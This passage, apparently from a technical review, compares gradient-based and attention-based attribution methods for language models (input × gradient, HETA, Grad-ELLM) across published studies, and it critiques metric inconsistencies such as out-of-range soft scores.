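Input × gradient did no better than random scores on Known 1000 and IMDb, and much worse than integrated gradients on SQuAD. The gap between input × gradient and LTP suggests that much of input × gradient's weakness comes from the ordinary backward pass, which is consistent with the earlier results on repaired gradients. However, Jantsch and colleagues partly used results on Known 1000 to choose how LTP balances its paths, so that comparison may favour LTP. They report the same ranking of methods on five other models.

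Huang and Chan's results for input × gradient on IMDb were better than these, although both studies used the same Llama model. In their insertion test, where lower is better, the method scored 0.129, clearly better than the 0.172 for random scores. Huang and Chan used much shorter reviews, and the two studies may also have computed different versions of input × gradient. Huang and Chan's soft measures need values between 0 and 1, so they probably used the L2 norm, while Jantsch and colleagues cite the dot-product version. The label "input × gradient" in a results table is therefore not enough to identify which version the researchers tested.

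Pramanik and colleagues compared HETA, which combines rollout, curvature and masking, with nine other methods. Their main tables include integrated gradients but neither value zeroing nor input × gradient. With Llama-3.1-70B on LongRA, a test of long-distance relations between words, HETA scored 9.9 on Soft-NC and 2.60 on Soft-NS, while integrated gradients scored 0.13 on both. HETA also led by a wide margin on TellMeWhy and WikiBio, and with two other models, GPT-J and Phi-3.

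These leads are hard to interpret because the study used the uncorrected soft measures. HETA may have scored higher partly because its maps kept or removed more words, and the main tables include neither those word counts nor a random baseline. The scale is also unclear, because the table contains a Soft-NS of 2.60 and a Soft-NC of −1.48, but under the definitions above Soft-NS can't exceed 1 and Soft-NC can't be negative. Attention rollout also has a Soft-NC of −1.48 on all three datasets, which would be very unlikely if each were measured separately.

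A second test in the study has a similar problem. The researchers joined an irrelevant story passage to a science passage containing the answer to a question. They took the attribution score of important words in the science passage and subtracted that of important words in the story. According to their description, the scores for each text add up to 1, so the difference can't be greater than 1, but HETA's reported results range from 4.25 to 5.10. These results must come from a different calculation, so they don't show what share of the attribution fell on the relevant passage.

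### Gradients at hidden layers

None of these four studies includes layer gradient × activation at a hidden layer in its main comparisons. Three of them computed the product at the input embeddings, and the translation study showed that results can change when it is computed at a later layer.

Grad-ELLM is the closest relative in these comparisons. For each selected layer, let $o$ be the attention output at the predicting position and $F$ the logit of the next word. Token $j$'s score is

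$$H_j = \max\Big(0,\ \lambda_j \, v_j \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial o}\Big)$$

where $v_j$ is its value vector and $\lambda_j$ a weight based on the query-key product. If $\lambda_j$ were the real attention weight, the product inside the brackets would estimate how much the logit would fall if we removed token $j$'s value from this attention output. Grad-ELLM thus combines the component that value zeroing removes with the output that gradient × activation explains. On Llama it took 0.32 seconds per IMDb review, less than 1% of the time for value zeroing.

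Grad-ELLM replaces the attention weights with query-key products rescaled to between 0 and 1, which spreads the scores over more tokens. With the original attention weights, its deletion score rose from 0.269 to 0.284 on Llama and stayed at about 0.270 on Mistral. These results are encouraging for methods that use gradients inside the model, but Grad-ELLM scores only what a token supplies to one position through attention, not the token's whole hidden state.

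Deleting input words would also be a poor test of a hidden-layer score, because a hidden state in a deep layer contains information from other words too. Zeroing the hidden state itself and rerunning the later layers would test the score more directly.
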